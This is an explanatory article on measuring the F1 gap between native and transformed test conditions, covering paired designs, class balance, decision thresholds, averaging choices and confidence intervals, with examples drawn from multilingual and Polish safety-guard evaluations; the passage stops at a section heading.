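# Estimating the difference in F1 between two test conditions, and what it shows about robustness

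## The F1 score and the gap between two test conditions

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and legitimate mail. Developers test it on a collection of inputs with known correct labels, called a test set, and summarize the results as a score. One of the most common scores is F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 (some papers multiply it by 100).

Developers also want to know whether the score drops when the inputs look different, so they often run the same test twice. In the native condition, the classifier gets the original inputs. In the transformed condition, it gets the same inputs after a change that should leave every correct label as it was, such as translation, paraphrasing or added noise. The F1 gap is the F1 in the native condition minus the F1 in the transformed condition, so a positive gap is a loss. A small gap is not enough on its own to show that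 the classifier is robust, though that is the usual conclusion.

### From counts to F1

Suppose a classifier sorts test items into two categories, "positive" and "negative", where the positive category is normally the one it is meant to find. Each item then falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is a positive item that the classifier labels positive, and a false negative (FN) is a positive item that it labels negative. A false positive (FP) is a negative item that it labels positive, and a true negative (TN) is a negative item that it labels negative.

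Precision is the share of flagged items that really are positive, TP/(TP+FP). Recall is the share of positive items that the classifier flags, TP/(TP+FN). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which means 2 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. The reciprocals are (TP+FP)/TP and (TP+FN)/TP, they add up to (2TP+FP+FN)/TP, and so

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The harmonic mean of precision and recall stays close to the lower of the two. If a fifth of the items are positive and a classifier labels every item positive, its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.2. Their ordinary average is 0.6, but F1 is 0.33.

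The F1 formula does not include true negatives. F1 depends only on the relevant items, those that are positive or that the classifier flags, and there are TP+FP+FN of these. A classifier with 160 true positives, 40 false positives, 40 false negatives and 760 true negatives has an F1 of 320/400 = 0.800 and an accuracy, the share of all items it gets right, of 0.920. Adding 9,000 easy negatives, none of which it flags, raises its accuracy to 0.992 but leaves its F1 at 0.800.

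This is the main reason people prefer F1 when positives are rare. Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores*, point out that a classifier can have high accuracy even if it misses most of the cases it should find. *CHILLGuard* (2026), which introduces a guard (a classifier that screens the messages going into or coming out of a chatbot) for Chinese text, gives a similar reason for using F1 as its core metric. *SingGuard* (2026) describes multilingual tests in which several guards flagged too little of the harmful non-English text, which inflated their accuracy while their recall collapsed.

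Takahashi and colleagues also note that F1 may be the wrong measure where true negatives matter. Although the formula leaves out true negatives, F1 still depends on prevalence, the share of test items that are positive.

### More than two classes, and more than one F1

The formula above is binary F1, computed for the positive class alone. With three or more classes, there are two common ways to get a single number. Micro-averaged F1 adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives across all classes and applies the formula once. Macro-averaged F1 applies the formula to each class separately and takes the unweighted mean, so a class with seven items counts as much as a class with seventy.

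When every item has exactly one correct label and gets exactly one prediction, micro-F1 equals accuracy. Each mistake is a false positive for the predicted class and a false negative for the correct class, so both totals equal the number of mistakes. The formula then reduces to correct predictions divided by all predictions.

Takahashi and colleagues work through a table of 100 items in three classes, with 7, 74 and 19 items. The classifier gets 2, 70 and 15 of them right, so micro-F1 is 0.87. The F1 scores of the separate classes are 0.308, 0.927 and 0.833, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.689. Macro-F1 is lower than micro-F1 almost entirely because of the class with seven items. Some papers use another macro-F1, the harmonic mean of the average precision and the average recall, which is 0.691 here. The two versions are close in this table, but they are 0.44 and 0.55 in one of Takahashi and colleagues'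 simulated cases, and the name "macro-F1" alone doesn't show which one was used.

### Guards in more than one language

Safety guards illustrate the two conditions well, because developers train most of them mainly on English but people use them in many languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) warns that a guard with a strong F1 in English can degrade sharply in other languages because its training never covered the boundary between safe and unsafe content in those languages.

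In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a test set that comes close to the ideal. They collected 1,341 messages in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, translated every one into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, and kept the original safety labels. WildGuard, an open guard model, had an F1 of 78.89 in Singlish (on the 0–100 scale), 68.82 in Chinese, 39.04 in Malay and 2.32 in Tamil. About 1,030 of the messages are unsafe, so WildGuard caught roughly a dozen of them in Tamil. Qwen3Guard had a slightly higher F1 in the three translations (between 82 and 85) than in Singlish (79.04), so all of its gaps are negative.

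A gap carries no information about the level of performance. Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, tested guards on dialogues in English and in ten African languages, with the safety policies translated as well. The 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard fell from an F1 of 97.26 to 78.27, a gap of 19 points. PolyGuard rose from 58.31 to 60.90, and the paper credits it with comparatively improved robustness. But in the African languages the guard that lost 19 points was still 17 points better than the guard that lost nothing. (The items were also not quite the same in the two conditions, since the researchers discarded poor translations.)

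A small gap can lead people to make strong claims. In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model on English and ten Indic languages. Its F1 on user messages was 0.8910 in English and averaged 0.8789 across the other ten languages, a gap of 0.0121. They concluded that the model substantially mitigates cross-lingual degradation. They may well be right, but they gave no confidence interval for the gap. They also describe their F1 as a weighted average in one place and as macro-F1 in others, and this inconsistency matters more than it might seem.

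### A worked example

An invented example makes the arithmetic easier to follow. A test set has 1,000 items, of which 200 are positive and 800 negative. The classifier sees every item in both conditions, which makes this a paired design. Each item then has one of four outcomes:

| Items | Flagged in both conditions | Flagged only natively | Flagged only when transformed | Flagged in neither | Total |
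|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 144 | 16 | 10 | 30 | 200 |
| Negative | 28 | 12 | 14 | 746 | 800 |

In the native condition, the classifier detects 144 + 16 = 160 positives and misses 40, and it wrongly flags 28 + 12 = 40 negatives. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.800. In the transformed condition, it detects 144 + 10 = 154 positives and misses 46, and it wrongly flags 28 + 14 = 42 negatives. Precision is 0.786, recall is 0.770, and F1 is 308/396 = 0.778, so the gap in F1 is 0.022.

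The net change is only six fewer true positives and two more false positives. The number of flips, items on which the prediction differs between the two conditions, is much larger, at 16 + 10 + 12 + 14 = 52, but most of them cancel out in the totals.

The choice of F1 changes the gap as well. Someone could treat "negative" as a class in its own right, with its own F1 (0.950 natively, 0.945 transformed), and average it with the F1 of the positive class. A weighted average counts each class in proportion to its number of items. The same 2,000 predictions then give a gap anywhere from 0.008 to 0.022, depending on the score:

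| Score | Native | Transformed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary F1 (positive class) | 0.800 | 0.778 | 0.022 |
| Macro-F1 over both classes | 0.875 | 0.861 | 0.014 |
| Weighted F1 over both classes | 0.920 | 0.912 | 0.008 |
| Accuracy (equal to micro-F1) | 0.920 | 0.912 | 0.008 |

Averaging F1 over both classes takes account of the true negatives, which binary F1 ignores. Here they are numerous and easy to classify, so they shrink the gap to little more than a third of its size in binary F1. A weighted gap of 0.012 and a binary gap of 0.012 are therefore different findings and are not comparable across papers. From here on, F1 in the worked example means binary F1.

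### Confidence intervals and coverage

The 1,000 items are a sample, and another 1,000 from the same source would have given a somewhat different gap, perhaps 0.035 or slightly below zero. We want to know the true gap, which is the gap we would get by testing on everything the source could supply. A confidence interval is a range, computed from the one sample, that shows how far the estimate may be from the true gap.

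Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, trace the definition of a confidence interval to the statistician Jerzy Neyman. If a hundred teams each drew their own 1,000 items and computed a 95% interval by the same method, about 95 of the intervals would contain the true gap, provided the method's assumptions hold. That share, called the coverage, is a property of the method. A team can't tell from its own interval whether it contains the true gap.

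Researchers often misinterpret confidence intervals. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how people read statistical results. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers saw a 95% interval from 0.1 to 0.4 and judged six statements about it, all of them designed to be false. One statement was that the true mean has a 95% probability of lying between 0.1 and 0.4. Only about 2% of respondents rejected all six, and experienced respondents did hardly any better. Other researchers have criticised the questionnaire's method. Another common mistake is to expect 95% of future estimates to fall inside the original interval. In simulations the figure is nearer 83%, because each new estimate has its own sampling error.

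A method's actual coverage can also fall short of its stated coverage. Takahashi and colleagues checked their intervals for macro-F1 by simulating a million data sets for each setting. In a case with one large class and two small ones, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 79.0% of the time with 25 items, 91.4% with 100 and 94.4% with 500.

A published interval can be further off than that. Chua and colleagues report a 95% interval of 78.82 to 78.96 for WildGuard's Singlish F1 of 78.89. They used the bootstrap, which redraws the test items with replacement many times and recomputes F1 each time. With 1,341 items, sampling error alone should put the limits roughly two points either side of the estimate, about thirty times as far from it as the printed limits. The printed interval is about as wide as an interval for the average F1 of a thousand redraws would be, and that is probably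 what it describes. As an interval for F1 itself, it would contain the true value far less than 95% of the time.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Questions to keep apart

Much of the confusion about small gaps comes from mixing up separate questions. One is how large the gap is. In the worked example, the estimate is 0.022, and a confidence interval shows which other values fit the data reasonably well.

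Whether the gap is small enough depends on how much loss the application can tolerate. A loss of 0.02 might be trivial for a spam filter and unacceptable in a screen for suicidal messages. In a small study, even a large gap may not differ significantly from zero, so a nonsignificant result does not show that the gap is negligible. Greenland and colleagues list this popular inference among the standard misreadings of significance tests. Researchers have to choose the tolerable loss on grounds other than the data, preferably before anyone has seen the results.

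A confidence interval for the gap accounts only for the random sampling of items from the same source under the same transformation. It does not cover other kinds of input, though claims of robustness usually do. Bean and colleagues treat robustness as one of the abstract properties that a benchmark can be said to measure only if its tasks represent the property.

The fall in F1 can depend heavily on the test data. *Plaintext Structure Vulnerability* (2025) trains classifiers on one data set to identify which cipher produced an encrypted text, and tests them on another. Across four data sets in a family the paper labels Regular, macro-F1 fell by 0.00 to 6.04% on average, which the paper calls strong robustness under moderate shifts. When the test data came from a set labelled Random, the average fall was 83.85 to 88.32%.

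## Designing the comparison so that the gap has one meaning

An F1 gap of 0.022 may come from the transformation, or it may arise because the two conditions differ in their items, share of positives, decision threshold or averaging method. Nobody can separate these causes afterwards from two published scores, so the evaluator has to rule out every cause except the transformation before running the test.

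### The same items or two separate test sets

The worked example uses a paired design, with the same 1,000 items in both conditions. If the native and transformed items were instead two separate samples of 1,000, their F1 scores would differ even if the transformation had no effect, because items vary a lot in difficulty. For the classifier in the example, two separate samples of 1,000 native items would differ in F1 by more than 0.03 about one time in three. In a paired design, an item that is hard in one condition is usually hard in the other, so most of its difficulty cancels out of the gap.

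Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the algebra for average scores such as accuracy. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance, and with separate test sets the covariance is zero. If both conditions have the same variance and their scores have a correlation of ρ, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − ρ. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves it. (Miller's numerical example at that correlation has a reduction of one third, but the formula gives a half.)

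The same holds for F1. Ju and Jiang (2021), in *A Note on Comparison of F-measures*, trained two classifiers on white wine data and ran both on more than a thousand random test sets of 1,000 items each. The two F1 scores had a correlation of 0.744, and their difference had a variance of 0.00171. An earlier method, which assumes the two scores are independent, gave a variance of 0.00537, about three times too high. On a typical test set, the difference was statistically significant only when the test accounted for the pairing. The mathematics is the same for two conditions as for two classifiers.

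In the worked example, a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.036 either side of the gap. With two separate sets of 1,000 items, it would extend about 0.062, and narrowing it to 0.036 would take nearly 3,000 items per condition. Hsu, Liu and Shyr (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis*, give a method for planning the size of an F1 comparison and note that using two separate data sets doubles the number of items required. They assume that the two sets of predictions are independent. Predictions for the same item in two conditions are nearly always positively correlated, so in practice separate sets require more than twice as many items.

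The benefit depends on that correlation, so it shrinks if a transformation is strong enough to change which items are hard. Even then pairing has no downside, which is why *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends it generally. Pairing also shows which items were affected. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, tested 44 image classifiers on clean and altered versions of the same pictures. They point out that a classifier can still get an altered picture right but with too little confidence for a system to accept the answer. Accuracy then stays the same, and only comparing the matched records shows which pictures were affected.

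The best argument for separate sets is realism. A machine translation of an English message is not what a Polish speaker would have typed, and real Polish messages have no English counterpart. Sometimes the available data are already in separate sets. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) tested a Polish safety classifier of the same name on 915 plain prompts and on 810 other prompts that wrap the request in a role-play or a fictional scene. F1 was 0.570 on the plain prompts and 0.551 on the wrapped ones, a drop of 0.019 with a 95% interval from −0.039 to 0.077. The drop combines the effect of the wrapping with every other difference between the two groups of prompts, including how many are harmful.

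### Class balance

Precision depends on how many negatives there are to flag wrongly, so F1 depends on prevalence. Write p for prevalence, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate, the share of negatives that the classifier flags. As shares of all items, the true positives are pr, the false negatives p(1 − r) and the false positives (1 − p)f, which gives

F1 = 2pr / (p + pr + (1 − p)f).

In the native condition of the worked example, r is 0.80 and f is 40/800 = 0.05. F1 is then 0.16/0.225 = 0.71 at a prevalence of 10%, 0.32/0.40 = 0.80 at 20%, and 0.80/0.925 = 0.86 at 50%. The classifier makes errors at the same rates throughout. In the transformed condition, r is 0.77 and f is 0.0525:

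| Prevalence | Native F1 | Transformed F1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.237 | 0.221 | 0.016 |
| 10% | 0.711 | 0.687 | 0.024 |
| 20% | 0.800 | 0.778 | 0.022 |
| 50% | 0.865 | 0.845 | 0.020 |

The gap changes much less than the scores do, as long as both conditions have the same prevalence. If the native set had 20% positives and the transformed set 10%, the gap would be 0.113, five times as large, and most of it would come from the difference in class balance.

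*Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) constructs a more extreme case, with recall fixed at 0.80 and the false-positive rate at 0.10. F1 falls from 0.842 when half the items are positive to 0.016 when one in a thousand is. Macro-F1 does not avoid this problem because, as *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) points out, each class's F1 depends on prevalence, and a few errors on the common class can change the average sharply when the other class is rare.

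Evaluators who have to use separate sets can correct for this. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes a calibrated F1, which amounts to measuring r and f in each condition and putting both pairs into the formula above with the same value of p. In the Baszta result, 45.1% of the plain prompts and 42.1% of the wrapped ones are harmful. The published F1 and recall imply false-positive rates of about 0.39 on the plain prompts and 0.33 on the wrapped ones. At a common prevalence of 45.1%, F1 on the wrapped prompts would be about 0.565, and the drop would be about 0.005 instead of 0.019. Górski and colleagues ran a rival classifier, Sójka, on the same prompts. Its F1 dropped by 0.087, and the same correction reduces that only to about 0.080.

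### Items whose transformation failed

A paired design starts with equal class balance but can lose it when transformations fail. A translation system may return the text untranslated, a language model may refuse to paraphrase it, or the transformation may change the item's correct label. In safety data, most of these failures are probably among the positives. When Górski and colleagues used a commercial model to generate self-harm prompts as training data, the provider's content filter let through 14 of 200 requests.

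Suppose the translation fails for 40 of the 200 positives in the worked example, and the evaluator drops them from the transformed condition only. Suppose also that the translation does not affect the classifier, so recall stays at 0.80 and the false-positive rate at 0.05. The transformed condition now has 128 true positives, 32 false negatives and 40 false positives, so its F1 is 256/328 = 0.780. The resulting gap of 0.020 comes entirely from dropping the 40 positives.

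Dropping items can also hide a gap, since items that are hard to translate may well be hard to classify. The real transformed counts are 154 true positives, 42 false positives and 46 false negatives, which give an F1 of 0.778. If 200 negatives whose transformation failed are removed, and the classifier had flagged 11 of them, F1 rises to 308/385 = 0.800 and the gap disappears. Removing only ten of the missed positives instead would raise F1 almost as much.

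The remedy is to drop the item from both conditions. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, which tested how missing apostrophes, missing accents and typing errors affect language models' accuracy (not F1) in French. Each question had an original, a lightly edited and a heavily edited version. They left out any question they could not edit at both levels. When human review found problems in four of the 4,200 triplets, they replaced all three versions of each.

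Dropping items from both conditions keeps the comparison fair but narrows what it covers. Yu and colleagues' results hold for questions with enough editable words, and the results of a translation test with many failures hold for text that the translation system can handle. A report should therefore give how many positives and how many negatives were dropped, and the native F1 with and without the dropped items.

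Two kinds of failure should stay in the comparison. If the deployed system itself translates each message before classifying it, a failed translation is part of the loss that the test is meant to measure. If the classifier is a language model and returns an unreadable answer, the item counts as a classifier error.

### The decision threshold

Most classifiers compute a score for each item and flag the item if the score reaches a threshold. Changing the threshold alone can change F1 by more than the gap in the worked example. In one scenario constructed by Baygin and colleagues, F1 on the test set is 0.695 at the default threshold of 0.5, 0.738 at the threshold that gave the highest F1 on separate validation data, and 0.515 at a threshold that gives a recall of at least 0.95.

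A transformation often lowers all the scores without changing their order much, so positives still score higher than negatives but fewer of them reach the threshold. Górski and colleagues found this pattern when they moved an early version of Baszta from its validation data to *Gadzi Język*, a set of 520 adversarial Polish prompts. (The prompts are not transformed versions of the validation texts.) The average predicted probability for texts about self-harm fell from 0.81 to 0.27, yet a random positive still outscored a random negative 94% of the time. Macro-F1 on the adversarial prompts was 0.178 with every threshold at 0.5 and 0.603 with thresholds chosen on those same prompts.

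An evaluator can keep the native threshold in both conditions or re-tune it for each. Keeping it measures how a deployed system would perform, since its operators have usually set one threshold and don't know which inputs will be altered. Re-tuning measures the F1 that the system's scores could still give if someone adjusted the threshold to the new inputs. I expect most readers of a robustness claim to care about deployed performance, so the fixed threshold should normally give the main result, with the re-tuned result reported beside it.

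Re-tuning the threshold requires a separate set of items. On a finite test set, F1 varies irregularly as the threshold moves, and its highest value is partly due to chance. The best F1 on the test items is therefore higher, on average, than the same threshold would achieve on new items. If the native condition keeps a threshold from earlier data while the transformed condition uses the one that maximizes F1 on its test items, only the transformed condition's F1 is inflated, and the gap comes out too small. The fair procedure is to set aside some items, tune both conditions on them by the same rule, and compute the gap on the rest.

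The published comparison between Baszta and Sójka shows how much is at stake. It involves two classifiers, not two conditions, but the mistake is the same. Górski and colleagues first set a tuned Baszta against Sójka's scores at its default threshold of 0.5. Then they tuned both on the same 187 prompts and tested them on the other 333:

| Score on *Gadzi Język* | Only Baszta tuned | Both tuned |
|---|---|---|
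| Micro-F1, Baszta / Sójka | 0.927 / 0.582 | 0.929 / 0.903 |
| Baszta's lead in micro-F1 | 0.345 | 0.026 |
| Macro-F1, Baszta / Sójka | 0.699 / 0.619 | 0.712 / 0.782 |
| Baszta's lead in macro-F1 | 0.080 | −0.070 |

The lead in micro-F1 shrank by more than 90%, to 0.026 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.049). The lead in macro-F1 changed sign, but its interval runs from −0.263 to 0.046, so it's unclear which of the two scores higher. Górski and colleagues report these results themselves and call the original macro-F1 lead an artifact. The test items differ slightly between the columns, but that can't explain changes this large. The remaining micro-F1 lead is weak evidence of quality, because flagging every prompt as crime already gives a micro-F1 of 0.910.

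The tuning items also have to resemble the inputs the classifier will receive. *Gadzi Język* has almost no safe text, and 505 of its 520 prompts count as crime. Tuning on it lowered Baszta's crime threshold to 0.025, and at that threshold the classifier flagged every safe text in another data set. After re-tuning on a balanced source, it flagged 5.5% of the safe texts, but its macro-F1 on *Gadzi Język* fell from 0.700 to 0.496.

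The choice may matter less for light edits. Yu and colleagues fitted a correction to the models' probabilities on original French questions and found that it also worked on the edited versions. Corrections fitted separately to each version were similar.

### Absolute or relative loss

The gap in the worked example is 0.022 as an absolute difference and 0.022/0.800 = 2.8% as a relative loss. Both forms are in use. For example, *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) includes a performance drop rate among its measures of robustness.

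The absolute gap and the relative loss can rank two losses differently. At a prevalence of 1%, the error rates of the worked example give a gap of 0.016, which is smaller than the earlier 0.022, but a relative loss of 6.8%, which is larger than the earlier 2.8%. Relative loss is useful when classifiers start from very different levels. Falls from 0.80 to 0.75 and from 0.10 to 0.05 are the same absolute gap, but the second halves the score. Relative loss becomes erratic when the native score is low, because the divisor is then small and uncertain.

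Averaging makes this worse because there are two ways to compute an average relative loss. Suppose F1 falls from 0.80 to 0.78 in one language and from 0.10 to 0.05 in another. The relative losses are 2.5% and 50%, which average 26%. But the mean F1 falls from 0.45 to 0.415, a relative loss of 8%. Anyone who reports an average relative loss has to specify which of these they computed.

A small absolute gap is also less impressive when the native score is low, because the score had little room to fall. At 20% prevalence, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.33, so a classifier that falls from 0.38 to 0.33 has a gap of only 0.05 but ends up scoring no better than that trivial rule. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that weak performance and instability tend to go together. They gave nine language models 24 versions of each question from six data sets, and average performance (not F1 in particular)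 accounted for 92.4% of the variation in how often a model gave the same answer to all 24. A small gap at a low native score may therefore result from many changed predictions whose effects on F1 largely cancel out.

The safest approach is to report both F1 scores and the absolute gap, from which readers can calculate the relative loss. The absolute size of a relative margin depends on the native score. A 5% margin is 0.040 at a native F1 of 0.80 and 0.020 at a native F1 of 0.40.

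### Macro or micro averaging

With several classes, macro-F1 gives each class the same weight, so a rare class can dominate the gap. *Gadzi Język* has five categories, and only four of its 520 prompts are positive for vulgarity. Suppose a classifier finds three of the four with no false positives, for an F1 of 0.857 in that category. If it misses one of those three after the transformation, the category's F1 falls to 0.667 and macro-F1 falls by 0.038, which is more than the whole gap in the worked example. Micro-F1 would fall by about 0.001.

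The confidence intervals reflect this. Baszta's macro-F1 of 0.699 has a 95% interval from 0.493 to 0.797. Without the vulgarity category, the interval runs from 0.569 to 0.763. The interval for micro-F1 runs from 0.903 to 0.949.

Micro-F1 is steadier than macro-F1 because the most common class supplies most of the counts, but this also means it may barely change when performance on a rarer class collapses. Crime accounts for 505 of the roughly 600 positive labels in *Gadzi Język*. If Baszta stopped detecting self-harm altogether, its micro-F1 would fall by only about 0.02, while its macro-F1 would fall by about 0.16. Macro-F1 is the better choice when every class matters and each has enough positives to measure. When a class has only a handful, the evaluator should collect more or report that class separately, with its counts.

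If dropped items leave a class with no examples, some programs average F1 over only the remaining classes, without warning. Baygin and colleagues got a macro-F1 of 0.667 or 0.444 from identical predictions, depending on whether the program inferred the list of classes from the data or received it in advance. Giving the program the same list for both conditions avoids this kind of gap.

### What to write down before running the test

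Each of these choices can be defended in more than one way, and an evaluator who has already seen the results will find it easy to defend the one with the smallest gap. A short written plan prevents that. For the worked example it could read as follows:

- The metric is binary F1, and the gap is an absolute difference.
- The items are the same 1,000 in both conditions, 200 of them positive. An item whose transformation fails leaves both conditions, and the report gives the number of such items for each label.
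- The threshold comes from separate native data and stays the same in both conditions. A second analysis re-tunes it for each condition on items outside the test set.
- The unit of sampling is the single item. If several items came from one document or one conversation, the unit would be the document or the conversation.
- The margin is a stated number in the same units as the gap, chosen for the application.

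The plan should also include storing the prediction for every item in both conditions, because totals alone are not enough to reconstruct a paired comparison. In the worked example, the item-level record shows 52 flips, but the totals (160 and 154 true positives, 40 and 42 false positives) are compatible with anywhere from 8 to 168. The width of the confidence interval depends on the number of flips.

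## Computing a confidence interval for the gap

To compute a confidence interval for the gap of 0.022 in the worked example, we need the gap's standard error, which is the standard deviation it would have over many repeated samples. An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The calculation is easier to follow for a single F1 score, and the gap then takes one more step. The calculations below assume that the items are independent, which is false if, for example, several questions concern the same document.

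### The standard error of one F1 score

F1 ignores true negatives, so the uncertainty in an F1 estimate depends on the number of relevant items, ν (nu) = TP + FP + FN. In *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023) follow Flores and colleagues in starting from a simpler quantity, F* = TP/ν, the share of relevant items that are true positives. F* is a proportion, so its variance is F*(1 − F*)/ν.

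F1 is a function of F*, namely F1 = 2F*/(1 + F*). The slope of that curve is 2/(1 + F*)², so a small change in F* changes F1 by about that many times as much. The variance of F1 is then roughly the slope squared times the variance of F*, an approximation known as the delta method. Replacing F* with F1/(2 − F1) gives

variance of F1 = F1(1 − F1)(2 − F1)² / (2ν).

In the native condition of the worked example, ν is 160 + 40 + 40 = 240 and F* is 0.667. The standard error of F* is 0.0304 and the slope is 0.72, so the standard error of F1 is 0.0219. In the transformed condition, ν is 242 and the standard error of F1 is 0.0231.

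A tempting shortcut is to treat F1 as if it were an accuracy and use F1(1 − F1)/n, where n is the number of test items. For the native condition this gives a standard error of 0.013 in place of 0.022, so the interval comes out at little more than half its proper width. The error grows as positives become rarer. Adding 9,000 easy negatives to the test set leaves F1 and its true standard error where they were, but the shortcut now gives 0.004. (The shortcut can also err in the other direction. If every item is relevant and F1 is above about 0.59, it overstates the standard error.)

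Lam and colleagues trained a language model to find suggestions in software forum posts and tested it on 833 posts, 87 of which contained a suggestion. The model had 77 true positives, 44 false positives and 10 false negatives, for an F1 of 0.740. The formula above gives a 95% interval of 0.674 to 0.807. The shortcut would give 0.711 to 0.770, which is less than half as wide, because it counts all 833 posts when only the 131 true positives, false positives and false negatives affect F1.

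In *Confidence Intervals for Evaluation of Data Mining*, Yuan and Jiang (2025) scored a logistic regression classifier on 10,000 items. The confidence interval for its accuracy ran from 0.929 to 0.942. The interval for its F0.5, a variant of F1 that gives precision more weight, ran from 0.032 to 0.149, nine times as wide. The classifier made about 650 errors and had few true positives, so fewer than 700 of the 10,000 items counted toward its F score.

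The formula can also be used to check published intervals quickly. Chua and colleagues give the AWS Bedrock guard an F1 of 66.50 in Singlish, with an interval from 66.42 to 66.58. For an interval this narrow, ν would have to be about 1.2 million relevant items, but their test set has 1,341 messages. About 1,027 of those are unsafe, so ν must lie between 1,027 and 1,341, and the interval should extend 2.4 to 2.7 points either side instead of the printed 0.08. The same guard's interval in Tamil (0.55 to 0.59, for an F1 of 0.57) is also about thirty times too narrow.

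WildGuard's printed interval was too narrow by the same factor. This fits the earlier explanation that the limits are for the average of a thousand redraws, since averaging divides the standard error by √1000, or about 32.

### Intervals that stay between 0 and 1

The Wald interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, is unreliable when counts are small. For example, the Bedrock guard's F1 of 0.57 in Tamil corresponds to about three unsafe messages caught. A Wald interval around it would run from −0.1 to 1.2, but F1 must lie between 0 and 1. If a classifier made no errors on a small test set, the Wald interval would have zero width.

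Lam and colleagues avoid both problems with two intervals based on a method by the statistician Edwin Wilson. The method finds the true values that would make the observed result unsurprising, computing the standard error separately for each candidate value. Their indirect version is easier to use. The evaluator enters TP successes out of ν trials into any program that computes a Wilson interval for a proportion, then converts both limits with 2F*/(1 + F*). In the native condition, 160 out of 240 gives 0.605 to 0.723 for F*, and so 0.754 to 0.839 for F1. The Wald interval is 0.757 to 0.843, so the choice of interval makes little difference at this sample size. For the Bedrock guard in Tamil, the Wilson interval is about 0.2 to 1.7.

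These intervals are for single scores. Lam and colleagues leave intervals for the difference between two F1 scores to future work and note that such intervals should account for the dependence between scores from the same test set.

### The standard error of the gap

If the two conditions were independent, their variances would add. The standard error of the gap would be the square root of 0.0219² + 0.0231², or 0.0318, and the 95% interval would run from −0.040 to 0.085. In a paired design, the calculation also has to subtract twice the covariance of the two scores from the summed variances.

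The simplest way to do this is item by item. Let D = 2TP + FP + FN, the denominator of F1. Each item then makes a contribution to F1:

- 2(1 − F1)/D for a true positive
- −F1/D for a false positive or a false negative
- 0 for a true negative

An item's contribution is approximately the change in F1 from adding one more item of the same kind. In the native condition D is 400, so a true positive contributes 0.001 and an error contributes −0.002. Adding one true positive would raise F1 from 0.800 to 0.801, and adding one error would lower it to 0.798. The contributions always sum to zero, and the sum of their squares is the variance of F1. For the native condition that sum is 160 × 0.001² + 80 × 0.002² = 0.00048, which matches the result of the formula with ν.

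Yuan and Jiang derive contributions of this kind for F1 and many other scores, along with the covariance between classifiers tested on the same items. Treating the two conditions as two classifiers gives the standard error of the gap. The evaluator subtracts each item's transformed contribution from its native contribution, squares the difference, adds up the squares and takes the square root. Items with the same label and the same pair of predictions have the same difference, so the worked example needs only eight rows. Contributions here are in thousandths and the last column is in millionths:

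| Label and predictions | Items | Native | Transformed | Difference | Items × difference² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, flagged in both | 144 | 1.00 | 1.12 | −0.12 | 2.2 |
| Positive, flagged only natively | 16 | 1.00 | −1.96 | 2.96 | 140.6 |
| Positive, flagged only when transformed | 10 | −2.00 | 1.12 | −3.12 | 97.5 |
| Positive, flagged in neither | 30 | −2.00 | −1.96 | −0.04 | 0.0 |
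| Negative, flagged in both | 28 | −2.00 | −1.96 | −0.04 | 0.0 |
| Negative, flagged only natively | 12 | −2.00 | 0 | −2.00 | 48.0 |
| Negative, flagged only when transformed | 14 | 0 | −1.96 | 1.96 | 54.0 |
| Negative, flagged in neither | 746 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

The last column adds up to 342.3 millionths, and the square root of that sum is 0.0185. The 95% interval for the gap is 0.022 ± 0.036, or −0.014 to 0.058. These data are compatible with anything from a slight improvement to a loss of nearly six points.

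The 52 flips account for more than 99% of the variance. A flip on a positive item counts for more than a flip on a negative one, because it turns a true positive into an error or the reverse, while a flip on a negative turns an error into an item that F1 ignores. This leads to a useful approximation. With a flips on positives and b flips on negatives, and with F and D averaged over the two conditions,

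variance of the gap ≈ [(2 − F)²a + F²b] / D².

In the worked example, a and b are both 26, and the standard error is again 0.0185. If an evaluator keeps only the totals, the number of flips in this example could be anything from 8 to 168, and the approximation shows how much the interval depends on that number. With 8 flips, the standard error would be 0.008 and the interval would run from 0.007 to 0.038, which excludes zero. With 168 flips, the standard error would be 0.033 and the interval would run from −0.043 to 0.088, which includes zero.

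If the flip rate stays the same, the width of the interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items. Narrowing the interval from ±0.036 to ±0.01 would take about 13,000 items, 2,600 of them positive.

The same calculation works for macro-F1, with each item's contribution being the average of its contributions to the per-class F1 scores. In the worked example, the gap in macro-F1 over both classes is 0.014 with a standard error of 0.011, so the interval runs from −0.009 to 0.036. The gap and its standard error are both smaller than for binary F1 by nearly the same proportion, so the evidence for a difference is no stronger.

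Yuan and Jiang recommend a small-sample correction that widens each score's interval as if a little random noise had been added to the averages used to compute the score. It raises the standard error of the native F1 from 0.0219 to 0.0233. But the correction treats the noise in each score as independent, so the noise does not cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. Applying it to the gap would raise the standard error from 0.0185 to 0.0217, which looks excessive for a test set of 1,000 items.

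### Why overlapping intervals are the wrong test

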